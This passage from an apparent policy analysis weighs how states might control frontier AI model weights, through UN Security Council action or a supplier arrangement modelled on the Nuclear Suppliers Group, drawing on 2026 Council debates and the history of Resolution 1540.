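On 11 September, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States, Security Council members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a republished UN News report, describes reportedly tense talks over references to specific groups and new wording on technology. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), the Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, singled out the internet and drones, and called for cooperation.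 Xinhua's summary does not mention AI. A presidential statement creates no legal duties but needs the agreement of all fifteen members, and even this mild text was evidently hard to obtain.

An informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which covered an open debate six days later. At that debate Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something closer to the specimen clause: common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which in his view earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. But he did not ask the Council to legislate,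 and pointed to the new global dialogue and scientific panel on AI as the places to build cooperation.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the same meeting against "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). This is a familiar complaint about American export controls, and Beijing could raise it against any licence requirement for weights. Xinhua's Chinese-language report (新华网) adds that Fu also wanted to stop terrorist organisations and extremists from using new technologies. He called safety and controllability a "bottom line". A clause that covered only non-state actors, with no list of friendly and unfriendly countries, would fit that position better than anything Washington has proposed.

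The Center on International Cooperation concludes that the Security Council's permanent members lack the consensus to create even a dedicated body on AI. It recommends adapting the Council's existing tools, for instance by holding regular briefings and making better use of its experts. The same lack of consensus would presumably block a binding clause on weights for now. Members could adapt an existing body such as the 1540 Committee, but they have often been unable to agree on its ordinary work.

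### A supplier arrangement

The countries that hold weapons-capable closed weights could instead form their own arrangement, modelled on the Australia Group or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It would need to include the United States and China. Britain, France and the main hosts of foreign data centres could also join. Unlike an Australia Group listing, the arrangement would cover both countries with leading developers.

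Members could agree on the first four parts of the specimen clause without a UN vote and apply them through national law. They could warn each other of thefts within hours. They could also promise that, before licensing a transfer another member had refused, they would consult that member, as the existing groups do. Ahlström notes that after 2001 the existing regimes could quickly extend their guidelines to non-state actors because they are informal. For weights this flexibility matters more than legal force, since members will have to revise the threshold and the security standard every year or so.

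The drawback, as Ahlström also notes, is limited membership. The network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan showed that nuclear smuggling can take place outside the clubs. The Stimson Center lists Khan's confession in February 2004 and the growing role of private manufacturers, shippers and brokers among the reasons for Resolution 1540. A country that hosted data centres but stayed outside an arrangement on weights could leave a similar gap. Members could narrow it by refusing to send weights to any country without adequate laws, which would give host countries a commercial reason to adopt them.

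The definition of related materials refers to multilateral arrangements, so the members could also argue that every UN state now had duties over weights, without a new resolution. Other states would object. Pakistan told the Council in 2004 that lists from closed regimes "cannot automatically be accepted by or imposed upon" states outside them, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst record. The resolution does not name the arrangements, so its text would not settle the dispute.

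Publication is as hard for a small group as for the Council. Suppose six states have developers able to build a dangerous model, and each would stop its release with a probability of 90 per cent. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

0.9^6 ≈ 0.53,

or little better than even. The decisions would not really be independent, because a government is more likely to hold its own developers back if it expects the others to do the same. An arrangement could create that expectation, but only if it included China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

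A supplier arrangement therefore looks like the better first step. It needs fewer signatures, and it could start with protection and theft warnings, where members' interests conflict least, and leave publication for later. It would also produce a text that some states had already tried, which would help if the Security Council had to write a binding clause quickly. The Council has passed general rules of this kind twice, once within three weeks of the attacks of September 2001 and once in the months after Khan's network came to light. It might act just as quickly if a stolen model contributed to an attack.
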